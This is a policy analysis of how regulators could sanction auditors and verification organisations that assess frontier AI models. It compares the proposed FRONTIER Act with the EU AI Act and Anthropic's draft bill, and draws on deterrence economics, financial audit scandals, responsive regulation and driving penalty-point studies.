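The EU AI Act already has graded sanctions for notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems before sale. Notified bodies do not license or certify frontier models, so they are only a partial parallel to IVOs. If a notified body no longer meets the requirements or neglects its duties, the national authority must hear its side and then restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Act also allows fines on notified bodies of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and requires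 them to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

The EU rules also require a notified body that loses its designation to tell its clients within ten days and to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months afterwards if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

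The FRONTIER Act has no such grace period. A developer whose IVO lost its licence would have to hire another, and might not find one available. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the IVO model, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the strongest independent testing comes from a few small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If only three or four IVOs existed, an Under Secretary might tolerate a poor one to keep assessments going.

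### Anthropic's bill would have no auditor licence

In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

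In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says that under the bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

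Competition between auditors is also central to the FRONTIER Act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails scrutiny. On this view, Anthropic's draft would keep the competition but remove the check that revocation provides.

Bullock also called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" in comments that appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, and credited it with employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. He added that someone who cared about safety but did not trust the executive branch might still want to limit the government's rule-making and shutdown powers. The same concern applies to auditor licences, because an administration that disliked a developer could threaten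 the licence of an IVO that kept giving the developer good reports.

Anthropic has described its draft bill as incomplete. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said Anthropic planned to propose requirements for evaluators and was considering how to stop developers from shopping for a favourable one. He also wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

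The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, in addition to an IVO, to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. This auditor would need relevant experience and could have no financial interest in the developer. It would not need a licence, so the Under Secretary would have none to revoke if it signed a dishonest report.

### What happened when financial auditors lost their standing?

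The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002. A jury convicted it in June, and it gave up auditing public companies by the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

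The threat of exclusion did much of the damage to Andersen, because many clients left before the verdict. But exclusion did not keep most of Andersen's people out of auditing, because many partners and staff moved to rival firms. The case also does not clearly show whether the sanction deterred other firms. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, in July 2002, so any improvement in those firms' audits could be due to the new law.

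Andersen's disgrace may have hurt its other clients too, as revoking an auditor's licence would in Ball's system. Chaney and Philipich, in *Shredded Reputation* (2002), found that these clients' shares fell abnormally in the three days after Andersen admitted destroying documents. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news about the same companies could explain the fall.

With Andersen gone, four large firms remained, and losing another would have left many big companies with very little choice of auditor. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors let it avoid a trial by paying $456 million and accepting supervision. The attorney general said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

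Regulators have been more willing to exclude small firms. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred BF Borgers, an audit firm with hundreds of public clients, over faulty work used in more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors immediately. The same year, China's regulators suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months rather than barring it permanently. They also fined the firm and closed one of its branches over its audits of the property developer Evergrande.

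It is harder to establish whether such sanctions improve the work of other auditors. Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang (2023), in *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?*, found better audits among unsanctioned firms after the PCAOB had punished others. That is evidence of general deterrence, but the PCAOB has mostly pursued small firms, and most of its sanctions have been milder than what happened to Andersen.

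Lamoreaux (2016) examined oversight as a whole by comparing foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of them in countries that blocked PCAOB inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it more likely that oversight caused the difference. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of fear of punishment from the effect of what auditors learned from inspections.

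*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the US public-company market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had done worse work than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Removing weak AI auditors could improve auditing in the same way, even if it deterred no one, but only if better auditors were ready to take over the work.

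## Why would the threat of losing a career deter misconduct?

Deterrence, where it works, prevents bad work, whereas a regulator can remove bad auditors only after they have done it. The standard economic account of deterrence comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. On this account, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Differences in costs and benefits are enough to explain why one person breaks a rule and another obeys it, without assuming that offenders have unusual motives.

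To compare punishments, Becker converts each of them into money. He counts restrictions on occupation as punishments, alongside fines and prison, and he prices a prison term partly by the earnings the prisoner loses. The same method puts a price on a lost career. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will obey the rule if:

p × (present value of lost extra earnings) > gain

p is her estimate of the chance that a regulator will catch and bar her. Her extra earnings are what she earns with her credential minus what she could earn without it. Present value accounts for people valuing later money less. At a discount rate of 5%, $300,000 a year from now is worth about $286,000 today.

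Suppose an AI auditor earns $500,000 a year, could earn $200,000 in another job and plans to work for ten more years. A lifetime bar would cost her $300,000 a year for ten years, which is worth about $2.3 million today. If she puts the chance of a bar at 10%, her expected loss is about $232,000. That would deter her from signing a false report for $200,000, but not for $1 million. To deter her at $1 million, the regulator would have to raise the chance to about 43%.

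A large enough fine could also deter misconduct, but few auditors could pay it. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh a gain of $1 million. A bar can take more from many professionals than a fine can, because their future earnings are worth more than their savings. But a bar also does more harm to the public. Becker points out that a fine transfers money from the offender to others, so society loses little beyond the expense of collecting it, while most other punishments hurt other people too. When a regulator bars a skilled auditor, the public loses any good work she would have done.

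### The licence as a bond

A bond is money that someone deposits as a guarantee and forfeits if they break a promise. A credential that raises its holder's income works similarly, because the holder forfeits the extra income if they lose the credential.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled companies in a market without courts. Customers cannot check a product's quality before they buy it, but if a firm cheats one of them, they all hear about it and stop buying. The threat of losing these customers keeps a firm honest only if the price includes a premium whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down until it just covers costs, the firm earns nothing extra from future honest sales and so has nothing to lose by cheating.

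A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat sells poor goods at the high price. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still deters cheating as long as the firm cannot expand its output too much when it cheats. At an interest rate of 5%, the limit is an increase of 20 times its honest output. An auditor who skipped the tests and let an AI system write her reports might come closer to that limit than a manufacturer would.

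Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths, physicians and lawyers earn more because people have to trust them. A mandatory licence can create such a premium by keeping competitors out, although clients then pay higher prices, while a voluntary certificate may create hardly any premium. If a certificate in AI auditing raised its holder's pay by $5,000 a year, losing it for ten years would cost her about $39,000, and a 10% chance of that loss would deter only misconduct that gained her up to about $3,900.

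An employer can use high pay as a bond too, but it works only if a dismissed worker would struggle to find an equally good job. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) gives a formula for the premium an employer must pay to stop workers from shirking. The premium rises with the effort the job takes and with the speed at which dismissed workers find new jobs, and it falls as the employer gets better at catching shirkers.

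For example, suppose proper work takes effort worth $20,000 a year to an employee, and the employer takes two years on average to catch someone who shirks. Suppose also that the interest rate is 5% and that 5% of workers leave each year for other reasons. The required premium is then $24,000 a year if dismissed workers need two years on average to find an equivalent job, and $484,000 a year if they need only a month.

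Dismissal is a weak threat to an AI researcher whom a rival laboratory would hire within weeks. Revoking a mandatory licence would be a much stronger threat, because she could not work for any employer in the field without it. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to build AI models, so only an agreement among employers or a formal bar could have a similar effect.

### When there is little left to lose

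The bond shrinks with the holder's expected future in the profession. The table shows the same auditor facing a 10% chance of a lifetime bar in four situations.

| Her situation | Value of the earnings at stake | Largest gain the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years left, $300,000 a year in extra earnings | $2.3 million | $232,000 |
| Two years left before retirement | $558,000 | $56,000 |
| Ten years left, but another job pays only $50,000 less | $386,000 | $39,000 |
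| Ten years left, with a 20% chance each year that her job disappears | $897,000 | $90,000 |

If she had two years left in her career, even the certainty of being barred would not deter her from taking $1 million. Shapiro and Stiglitz similarly argue that workers who expect to leave anyway have less reason to protect their jobs. An auditor who expects AI to take over her work within a few years also has less to lose, as does an engineer who could move to an equally well-paid job outside AI.

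Owning shares in an employer can also make misconduct worth the risk of losing a career. If a safety manager owns $20 million of her employer's shares and a false report would raise their price by 5%, she gains $1 million by signing it. Her wealth also makes her future salary matter less to her.

An employer can weaken a fine by paying it for an employee, but it cannot serve a ban for her. A developer could still offer her $2.3 million in compensation, or a well-paid job the ban does not cover, and a false report might be worth far more than that to a large company. But a court would be unlikely to enforce such a secret promise, so she would have to trust the company to keep it, even though it was asking her to lie.

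### If a small breach already costs everything

Catching offenders is expensive, so Becker's model implies that if offenders care only about average outcomes, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely harshly. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) argues against this because a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The expected punishment has to rise with the seriousness of the offence to preserve what Stigler calls marginal deterrence.

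A career ban is hard to scale to the severity of a violation, because a person can lose a career only once. If skipping one safety test is enough to end an auditor's career, inventing the results of all the others adds nothing to the penalty. Reserving the ban for serious violations would restore marginal deterrence, as would making those violations more likely to be caught. Stigler notes that the authorities pursue larger crimes more persistently. If the chance of a ban were 10% for skipping a test and 50% for inventing results, the same penalty would give our auditor an expected loss of $232,000 for the first and about $1.2 million for the second.

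The risk of detection also grows with the number of offences. If an auditor signs ten false reports, each with a 10% chance of detection, the regulator has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. Stigler concludes that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at large sums. Similarly, a ban may stop an auditor from selling ten false reports for $100,000 each but leave her willing to sell one for $1 million.

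Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence too, because it reduces the extra risk that comes with breaking the rules. If an honest auditor had a 4% chance of losing her licence and a dishonest one had a 10% chance, dishonesty would add only six percentage points. The threat would then deter misconduct that gained her up to about $139,000, down from $232,000. Rules like those in the FRONTIER Act have this drawback, because an IVO could lose its licence under them without having done anything wrong.

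### How stigma can help or trap

Clients may avoid an offender even after her ban ends. Rasmusen (1996) argues in *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality* that this stigma has a legitimate purpose, because people learn something useful about an offender from her conviction. The stigma also adds to the punishment at no cost to the state.

But the stigma is weaker when people think offending is common, and Rasmusen shows that this can leave otherwise similar societies with different amounts of crime. If clients believe that only 2% of auditors lie, an auditor found to be dishonest stands out and loses a lot of business. If they believe that half of all auditors lie, they will pay little extra for a clean record. Auditors then have less to lose, so more of them lie, as the clients expected.

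Stigma can similarly make an individual more likely to reoffend. Suppose our auditor returns from a two-year suspension with eight working years left. If clients treated her as before, she would again earn $300,000 a year more than in another job, and a 10% chance of a lifetime bar would deter misconduct that gained her up to about $194,000. If they trusted her so little that she earned only $20,000 a year more, the same threat would deter misconduct that gained her up to about $13,000. Clients' expectation that she would lie again would therefore make her more likely to do so. A lifetime bar avoids this problem within the profession, but it also excludes people who would have behaved well.

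Stricter enforcement does not always increase stigma. *The Economics of Stigma* (2007) argues that when the authorities detect more offenders, it becomes harder to find a business partner without a record, and people may become less choosy. This could happen quickly in frontier AI auditing, where developers have only a handful of experienced organisations to choose from.

### Is it better to catch more offenders or punish them harder?

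If people respond only to the expected penalty (its chance multiplied by its severity), doubling either one has the same effect. But Becker shows that people who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty, while those who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment.

Discounting is another reason to expect longer bans to add little deterrence. For an auditor with more than 20 working years left, doubling the chance of a ten-year ban doubles the expected loss, but doubling the ban's length to 20 years increases it by only 61%, because the later years count for less. If she discounts the future at 20% a year, the increase is 16%.

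*Getting Deterrence Right* (Mears and Stafford, 2025) emphasises that the severity and likelihood of a penalty also interact, so a harsher penalty may achieve little if offenders are unlikely to face it. If the chance of a sanction is 1%, extending our auditor's ban from 10 to 20 years would add about $14,000 to her expected loss. Raising the chance to 10% while keeping the 10-year ban would add about $208,000.

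The evidence from ordinary crime mostly favours certainty. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, which builds on a review he published in 2013, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows. Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment in particular:

- A randomised trial found that people were much more likely to pay overdue court fines when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
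- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction.
- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending hardly changed at age 18, when people start to face adult punishments.
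- A survey of young men across the US found that they thought jail for car theft was more likely once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Other reviews broadly agree. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The finding about work supports the idea of a bond, since people with good jobs have more to lose. It also suggests that barring people from their profession could backfire, because someone who loses access to well-paid legal work may be more tempted to make money dishonestly.

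These results do not apply directly to professionals. Most of the studies concern prison and street crime, and many of the offenders were young. A 50-year-old auditor may plan further ahead and have much more to lose. Nagin also distinguishes the effect of having a punishment from the effect of making it longer. His evidence gives reason to doubt that extending an already long sentence deters much more crime and, by analogy, that a lifetime ban would deter much more misconduct than a ten-year one. It has little bearing on introducing a ban where offenders previously faced only a warning.

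Nagin suggests that certainty matters partly because people can lose their social and economic standing when they are arrested, whatever sentence follows. A professional investigation may have the same effect, since Arthur Andersen lost clients before its verdict. For an AI auditor who depends on a few large clients, the announcement of an inquiry could do more damage than the eventual sanction. That makes the threat more powerful, but it also hurts auditors whom the inquiry later clears.

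### What deters companies?

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. They compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the single strategies, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Combined strategies had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

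An earlier version of the review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), was less encouraging. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, whereas the later review found its effect on companies. Less rigorous studies were more likely to report that an intervention worked, which suggests that weak methods produced some of the apparent deterrence.

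The two reviews therefore do not settle which single strategy works. 3ie, an organisation that appraises evidence reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in that by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the later review as diligent but thought the studies behind it were limited for most of its tests.

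Both reviews also put many different penalties into broad groups, so they cannot show whether losing a licence deters a company more than paying a fine. They best support combining penalties with regular inspections, which fits the formula because inspections raise the chance that a violation has consequences. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend that inspectors also cooperate with companies and educate them. For AI developers, that might mean an inspector who explains how to fix a weak safety test and returns to check whether the company has fixed it.

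### Carelessness and pressure from above

The formula assumes that people choose to break the rules. An auditor who overlooks a dangerous flaw hasn't chosen to break them, and Stigler accepts that a first offence may be almost accidental. The threat of a ban can still affect how careful the auditor is, but only if she knows roughly how often she makes mistakes and how much a precaution would reduce them.

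Suppose a second reviewer would cost her $40,000 a year and cut her annual chance of missing a serious flaw from 5% to 2%. If half of such failures led to a lifetime bar, the reviewer would reduce her annual chance of a bar by 1.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $35,000 to her, so she would not hire the reviewer. If every failure led to a bar, the benefit would be about $69,000 and she would. But people who underestimate their own error rate will take too few precautions under either rule. Training or a compulsory second review may help more than a harsher penalty.

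The formula also assumes that the person who risks the sanction receives the gain. In corporate crime, the gain often goes to someone else. Simpson and colleagues describe a head of tax at Tyco, an industrial company, who had transactions backdated to avoid reporting a $170 million capital gain. This benefited the company, not him personally, although they add that such crimes can lead indirectly to promotions and bonuses.

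An employee may also break the law because she could be fired for refusing. If our auditor's firm told her to sign a false report, she might face a 50% chance of dismissal for refusing, followed by two years without a comparable job. Refusing would cost her about $279,000 on average, while signing would cost her about $232,000 if it carried a 10% chance of a lifetime bar. She would lose less by signing, even if she received nothing for it. If the chance of a bar were 20%, signing would cost her about $463,000 on average, and she would do better to refuse.

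A professional's refusal to sign would protect the public only if the firm could not find someone else to do it. A manager who can easily replace her loses little when a regulator bars her, so the regulator would also have to threaten the manager's career or the firm's licence.

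## How are penalties graduated, and does gradual escalation work?

Graduated penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation, the offender's culpability and the number of earlier offences. They preserve what Stigler called marginal deterrence, because someone who has broken one rule still has more to lose by breaking another.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known scale comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew it as a pyramid, with the measures a regulator should use most often at the wide base. One of their examples has six levels:

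1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Temporary suspension of a licence, or closure of a plant
6. Permanent revocation of the licence

The regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company fails to comply. Once the company complies, the regulator becomes cooperative again. The idea comes from tit-for-tat, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates until the other player cheats, then retaliates, and cooperates again as soon as the cheating stops.

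The case for starting gently rests partly on Braithwaite's interviews in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that some managers cared mainly about profit, while others wanted to obey the law or look after their patients even if they wouldn't be punished for doing less. Threatening conscientious managers insults them and can make them resist, but trusting profit-driven ones lets them cheat. A regulator often can't tell which kind of manager it is dealing with, but it can find out by trying persuasion first. Persuasion also takes less time than prosecution, and a mine inspectorate that prosecutes everyone will spend most of its time in court instead of inspecting mines.

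Intermediate penalties make the threat believable. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows that this will almost never happen and can ignore smaller demands. The FRONTIER Act could create the same problem with IVOs, because revocation is the bill's only penalty designed for them. Intermediate penalties also make delay less profitable. A company that saves $100,000 for each month it puts off a safety fix will keep negotiating as long as it isn't fined for the delay, but it has less reason to do so if the fine rises every month.

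Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a harsher penalty at the top lets a regulator settle more cases by persuasion. They point to a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers, such as closing a business or halting an oil rig, and hardly ever used them. But the study could not measure how well the regulators achieved their goals. Their restraint might mean that companies obeyed, or that the regulators let violations pass. Braithwaite later qualified the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), because violence at the top of a pyramid can backfire.

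### Objections to the pyramid

A company that expects only a friendly talk after its first violation has little reason to avoid that violation. Defenders of the pyramid reply that regulators need not use every level in turn. *Responsive regulation*, a summary on Braithwaite's website, describes only a presumption in favour of the lower levels, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020) stresses that the pyramid is just one way to apply the theory. This flexibility makes the pyramid more sensible but also harder to test, since a regulator that starts at the top could still claim to be following it.

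Escalation also depends on noticing that a company has not complied. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what theories like the pyramid offer a regulator that struggles with detection and cannot easily redeploy its staff. Part of the answer may be that friendly inspectors learn more. Ayres and Braithwaite report that in American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff. Employees of an AI developer could give similar tips, although some own shares that would lose value if they did.

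Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the repeated contact that builds cooperation also makes it easier for an industry to corrupt its regulator or win it over. The Australian regulators prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies, oversaw a single industry and hired many inspectors from it. A frontier AI regulator would probably fit all three descriptions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups a formal role in enforcement, alongside rights of appeal to independent courts.

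Braithwaite's summary cites the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which favoured combined strategies, as evidence that the pyramid works. But a regulator can combine inspections and fines without escalating from one to the other, so the review supports the pyramid only indirectly.

### Light penalties in shared pastures and fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by studying communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. Where the arrangements had lasted for generations, people who broke the rules usually faced graduated penalties, imposed by other users or by officials accountable to those users. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules on common land might only demand some sake, but the village could ostracise or banish the worst offenders.

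A small penalty can be enough when neighbours are watching. It reminds the offender that people notice violations, and it reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying. It also avoids alienating someone who broke a rule once because of a bad harvest.

One objection is that light penalties may result from trust rather than create it, because communities that already cooperate well have little need for harsh ones. Ostrom also examined communities whose arrangements had failed, which strengthens her comparison, but a handful of case studies cannot isolate the effect of one feature. Another objection is that her findings may not apply elsewhere, because villagers see each other every day and a pasture can usually recover from one season of overgrazing. Her supporters can answer that she never recommended small fines on their own, only alongside monitoring and the possibility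 of harsher penalties.

There are about as many frontier developers as households in a small village, but developers can hide their work from each other much more easily than villagers can. A single violation could also cause permanent harm.

### Reprimand, probation, suspension or revocation?

The pyramid has regulators focus on how a company responds. Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) start instead from whether a professional is fit to practise. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, they argue that licensing boards should discipline people to protect the public, and match each of a board's four main tools to a judgement about the person.

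| Tool | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Reprimand | She is competent and ethical now, so she can practise without restrictions |
| Probation with conditions | She meets the standard only under certain conditions, such as a monitor reviewing her work |
| Suspension | She does not meet the standard even with conditions, but training or treatment could change that |
| Revocation | Her lapses are so serious that she is unlikely ever to be trustworthy |

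On this theory, a first offence can lead straight to revocation. A second chance makes sense when the misconduct has a clear cause that the professional can fix, such as outdated skills or an addiction, but much less sense when they have used their licence for personal gain. A doctor who sells prescriptions already knows it is wrong, so a training course would teach her nothing relevant.

Allensworth and Gallagher think boards should almost never give a third chance. Someone who has been through the process once has already feared losing her livelihood and been told exactly what she must change, so another round is unlikely to help if she offends again. They describe a Tennessee doctor who lost the right to prescribe controlled drugs after a criminal case, then sold prescriptions in a colleague's name while on probation. The board later let him practise again, and their data suggest such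 leniency is common.

The argument for escalation is strongest when both offences were serious and the first penalty gave the offender a real opportunity to change. A board therefore has to consider how serious the offences were as well as how many there were. If an AI auditor missed one reporting deadline in 2027 and another in 2035, the board would learn almost nothing about her honesty from the second lapse.

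### What has to happen before someone loses a licence?

In the US, a professional licence is legally a form of property, so a board must give the holder notice and a hearing before revoking or restricting it. Allensworth and Gallagher describe the usual sequence. Investigators collect documents and interview witnesses, a lawyer for the board sends formal charges, and the two sides try to negotiate a settlement. If they can't agree, the case goes to a hearing that resembles a trial. Most boards need to show only that the misconduct probably happened, but some need clear and convincing evidence.

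A reprimand doesn't stop anyone from working, so a shorter procedure may be fair if the professional can see the allegation and answer it before the board publishes anything. Probation requires a more precise order, so that both sides can tell whether the professional has complied. For example, a board can enforce "send every test plan to an outside reviewer for 12 months", but "improve your safety testing" is too vague.

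Most boards can suspend a licence immediately, before a full hearing, when waiting would endanger the public. The hearing should follow quickly because the professional may be innocent. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders against dangerous models work much the same way.

In British hearings for doctors, the tribunal first decides what happened, then whether the doctor is unfit to practise now, and only then what the sanction should be. It must follow published guidance on sanctions, and a court may overturn its decision if it doesn't. A similar structure for AI would make it harder for a panel to excuse someone for falsifying a report just because they seemed likeable.

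American courts can overturn a board's penalty but cannot make it harsher. In the UK, an oversight body can appeal against a sanction it considers too lenient. The law must also specify whether the penalty applies during an appeal. Nigeria's computing law delays striking off until the appeal is over. This protects innocent people but would be a poor rule for someone likely to cause a disaster in the meantime.

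Readmission needs rules on when someone can apply and who bears the burden of proof. A British tribunal suspended a doctor for drug offences and required her to prove her fitness before she could return. New evidence later showed that she had misled the tribunal, and a second panel removed her from the register. If the regulator had been required to prove she was still unfit, she might have returned to work before the evidence emerged.

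### Four invented AI cases

Suppose a country licensed both frontier developers and the safety managers who sign their reports. A graduated scale might treat four violations as follows.

| Violation | Penalty for the individual | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An incident report arrives three days late | Reprimand for the safety manager | Warning, with a daily fine if it happens again |
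| The safety manager skips a required test to meet a launch date | A year's probation, with an outside reviewer | Fine, and no release until the test is complete |
| The safety manager changes a failed evaluation to a pass | Revocation | Large fine, and no new releases until an outside auditor repeats the evaluations |
| Executives knowingly release a model above the legal limit on catastrophic risk | Revocation for any licence holder who approved it, and a bar on the executives | Emergency suspension of the model, then a hearing on revoking the developer's licence |

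The late report would deserve more than a reprimand if the manager had held it back until the company finished raising money, or if the incident was still putting people in danger. The penalty for the skipped test depends largely on which test it was. Skipping one of five similar checks on ordinary software errors is far less serious than skipping the only check on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A manager who deliberately skipped that check should face at least suspension.

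Falsifying an evaluation is deliberate, so there is less room to reduce the penalty. A long suspension might be enough for a junior manager who changed the score because her boss threatened to fire her, and who reported it the next day. The boss should then lose his licence. Her confession counts for more if she makes it before anyone suspects her, because people can express remorse at a hearing just to get a lighter penalty. If the unlawful release resulted from a genuine mistake about the risk, it would be a different violation, and the penalty might fall to a fine and probation.

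The regulator should be careful about tying penalties to how much harm occurred. If two managers skip the same test and only one of their models turns out to be dangerous, both took the same risk. Basing the penalty mainly on the risk each manager could have foreseen would also let the regulator act before anyone gets hurt.

The two theories can lead to different responses to the same person. Suppose the manager who skipped the test apologises and cooperates fully, but the investigation shows that she doesn't understand how to run it. Under the pyramid she would probably be given persuasion and help, while under Allensworth and Gallagher's theory she would probably be suspended until she has learned. Suspension is the better response for a job in which one bad test could lead to a catastrophe.

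### When should a regulator skip the lower steps?

A regulator that escalates gradually finds out whether a warning worked by waiting to see if the developer repeats the violation. This is reasonable only if society could tolerate the harm from a second violation. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of repeating a violation after a warning, and halting its model would cost $20 million. If a repeat would cause $100 million of damage, the expected loss from a warning is $5 million, so the warning is the better choice. If a repeat could cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $500 million, and the regulator should halt the model.

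If even the first violation could be irreversible, the regulator would have to treat earlier steps, such as hiding a failed test or preparing an unapproved release, as serious violations. In sexual misconduct cases against doctors, for example, tribunals following British guidance should treat predatory behaviour towards a patient as equally serious even if no sexual contact has followed.

A regulator that acts early relies on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes respond to false alarms. It can limit the damage by skipping straight to a temporary measure rather than a permanent one. If it delays a release by three weeks and the model proves safe, the developer loses three weeks of sales, but a developer whose licence is revoked by mistake may go out of business before getting it back.

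### Do drivers behave better when they are close to losing their licence?

Penalty points for drivers offer some of the clearest evidence on escalation. Each offence carries points as well as a fine, and a driver with too many offences loses their licence.

Italy introduced penalty points for driving offences in July 2003. De Paola, Scoppa and Falcone (2013), in *The deterrent effects of the penalty points system for driving offences*, looked for a sudden change in accidents and deaths at that date, after allowing for factors such as weather, police patrols and petrol prices. They found that accidents fell by about 9% and deaths by about 30%. Drivers also responded more to the points system for offences whose penalties had changed sharply.

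*Points or Prison?* (Bruzzone, Castriota and Tonin, 2019) compared the 300 days before and after the same reform and found a 12% fall in deaths. The gap between 12% and 30% means that the estimated effect depends heavily on the method. The paper also cites a 2012 review by Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, which found that points systems in various countries mostly reduced accidents and deaths by 15–20%.

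Bruzzone and colleagues then looked at a 2016 Italian law that threatened drivers who killed or seriously injured someone with long prison sentences. The law prevented about one death a day and had no clear effect on injuries, whereas points had prevented about 2.3 deaths and 58 injuries a day. But Italian roads were much safer by 2016, and the two reforms reduced deaths by similar percentages, so the difference in daily deaths prevented is not strong evidence that frequent, mild penalties work better than rare, severe ones.

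These studies measure the effect of a whole new system, not of moving closer to losing a licence. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2009) comes closer to testing escalation itself. It followed about 40,000 Quebec drivers from 1983 to 1996. Drivers lost their licences if they collected 12 points within two years, or 15 from 1990 onwards. Careless drivers collect more points, so without deterrence the risk of another violation should keep rising with the total. Instead, the risk rose up to seven points and then fell, and at nine points it was 19% lower than at seven. The evidence for accidents was weaker, perhaps because some drivers near the limit watched out for the police without driving more safely.

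*Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety* (Chandler, 2012) used the records of almost 3 million Quebec drivers, whose points expire after two years. It compared drivers with the same point total, some of whom were about to have three points removed. Drivers were more careful when they were close to the limit than after they moved away from it. Among drivers with ten points, 12.2% of those whose points expired committed a violation in the next two months, compared with 8.1% of the others. Among those with 14 points, the figures were 10.7% and 5.9%. There was no sign of deterrence below nine points.

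Drivers also found ways around the points system. Quebec added points on the date of conviction, and drivers who would lose their licence at their next conviction took three to four months longer to be convicted, which gave old points time to expire. *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents* (Benedettini and Nicita, 2011) argues that Italian drivers used their points on the offences that benefited them most. *Warning, Learning and Specific Deterrence*, by the same researchers, followed 50,000 Italian drivers from 2003 to 2009 and found that the deterrent effect on repeat offenders faded over time.

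### Would points work for AI professionals?

An AI auditor near the points limit would have even more reason than a driver to be careful, because she could lose most of her income. But points work only if the regulator catches small violations often. Quebec recorded more than a million traffic violations in 2007. If an AI regulator detected 10% of an auditor's minor violations and revoked her licence after five detected violations in two years, she could commit about 50 in that period before she would expect to lose it.

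Points would therefore suit duties that a regulator can check every time, such as filing reports on schedule and keeping complete records. A developer could still plan to use up its allowance of points, for instance by filing late whenever an incident was embarrassing. Giving more points for late reports of serious incidents would make that harder, and counting points from the date of the violation would remove the incentive to delay the case. Falsified evaluations and unlawful releases should stay outside the points system, so that nobody can treat a first offense as part of their allowance.

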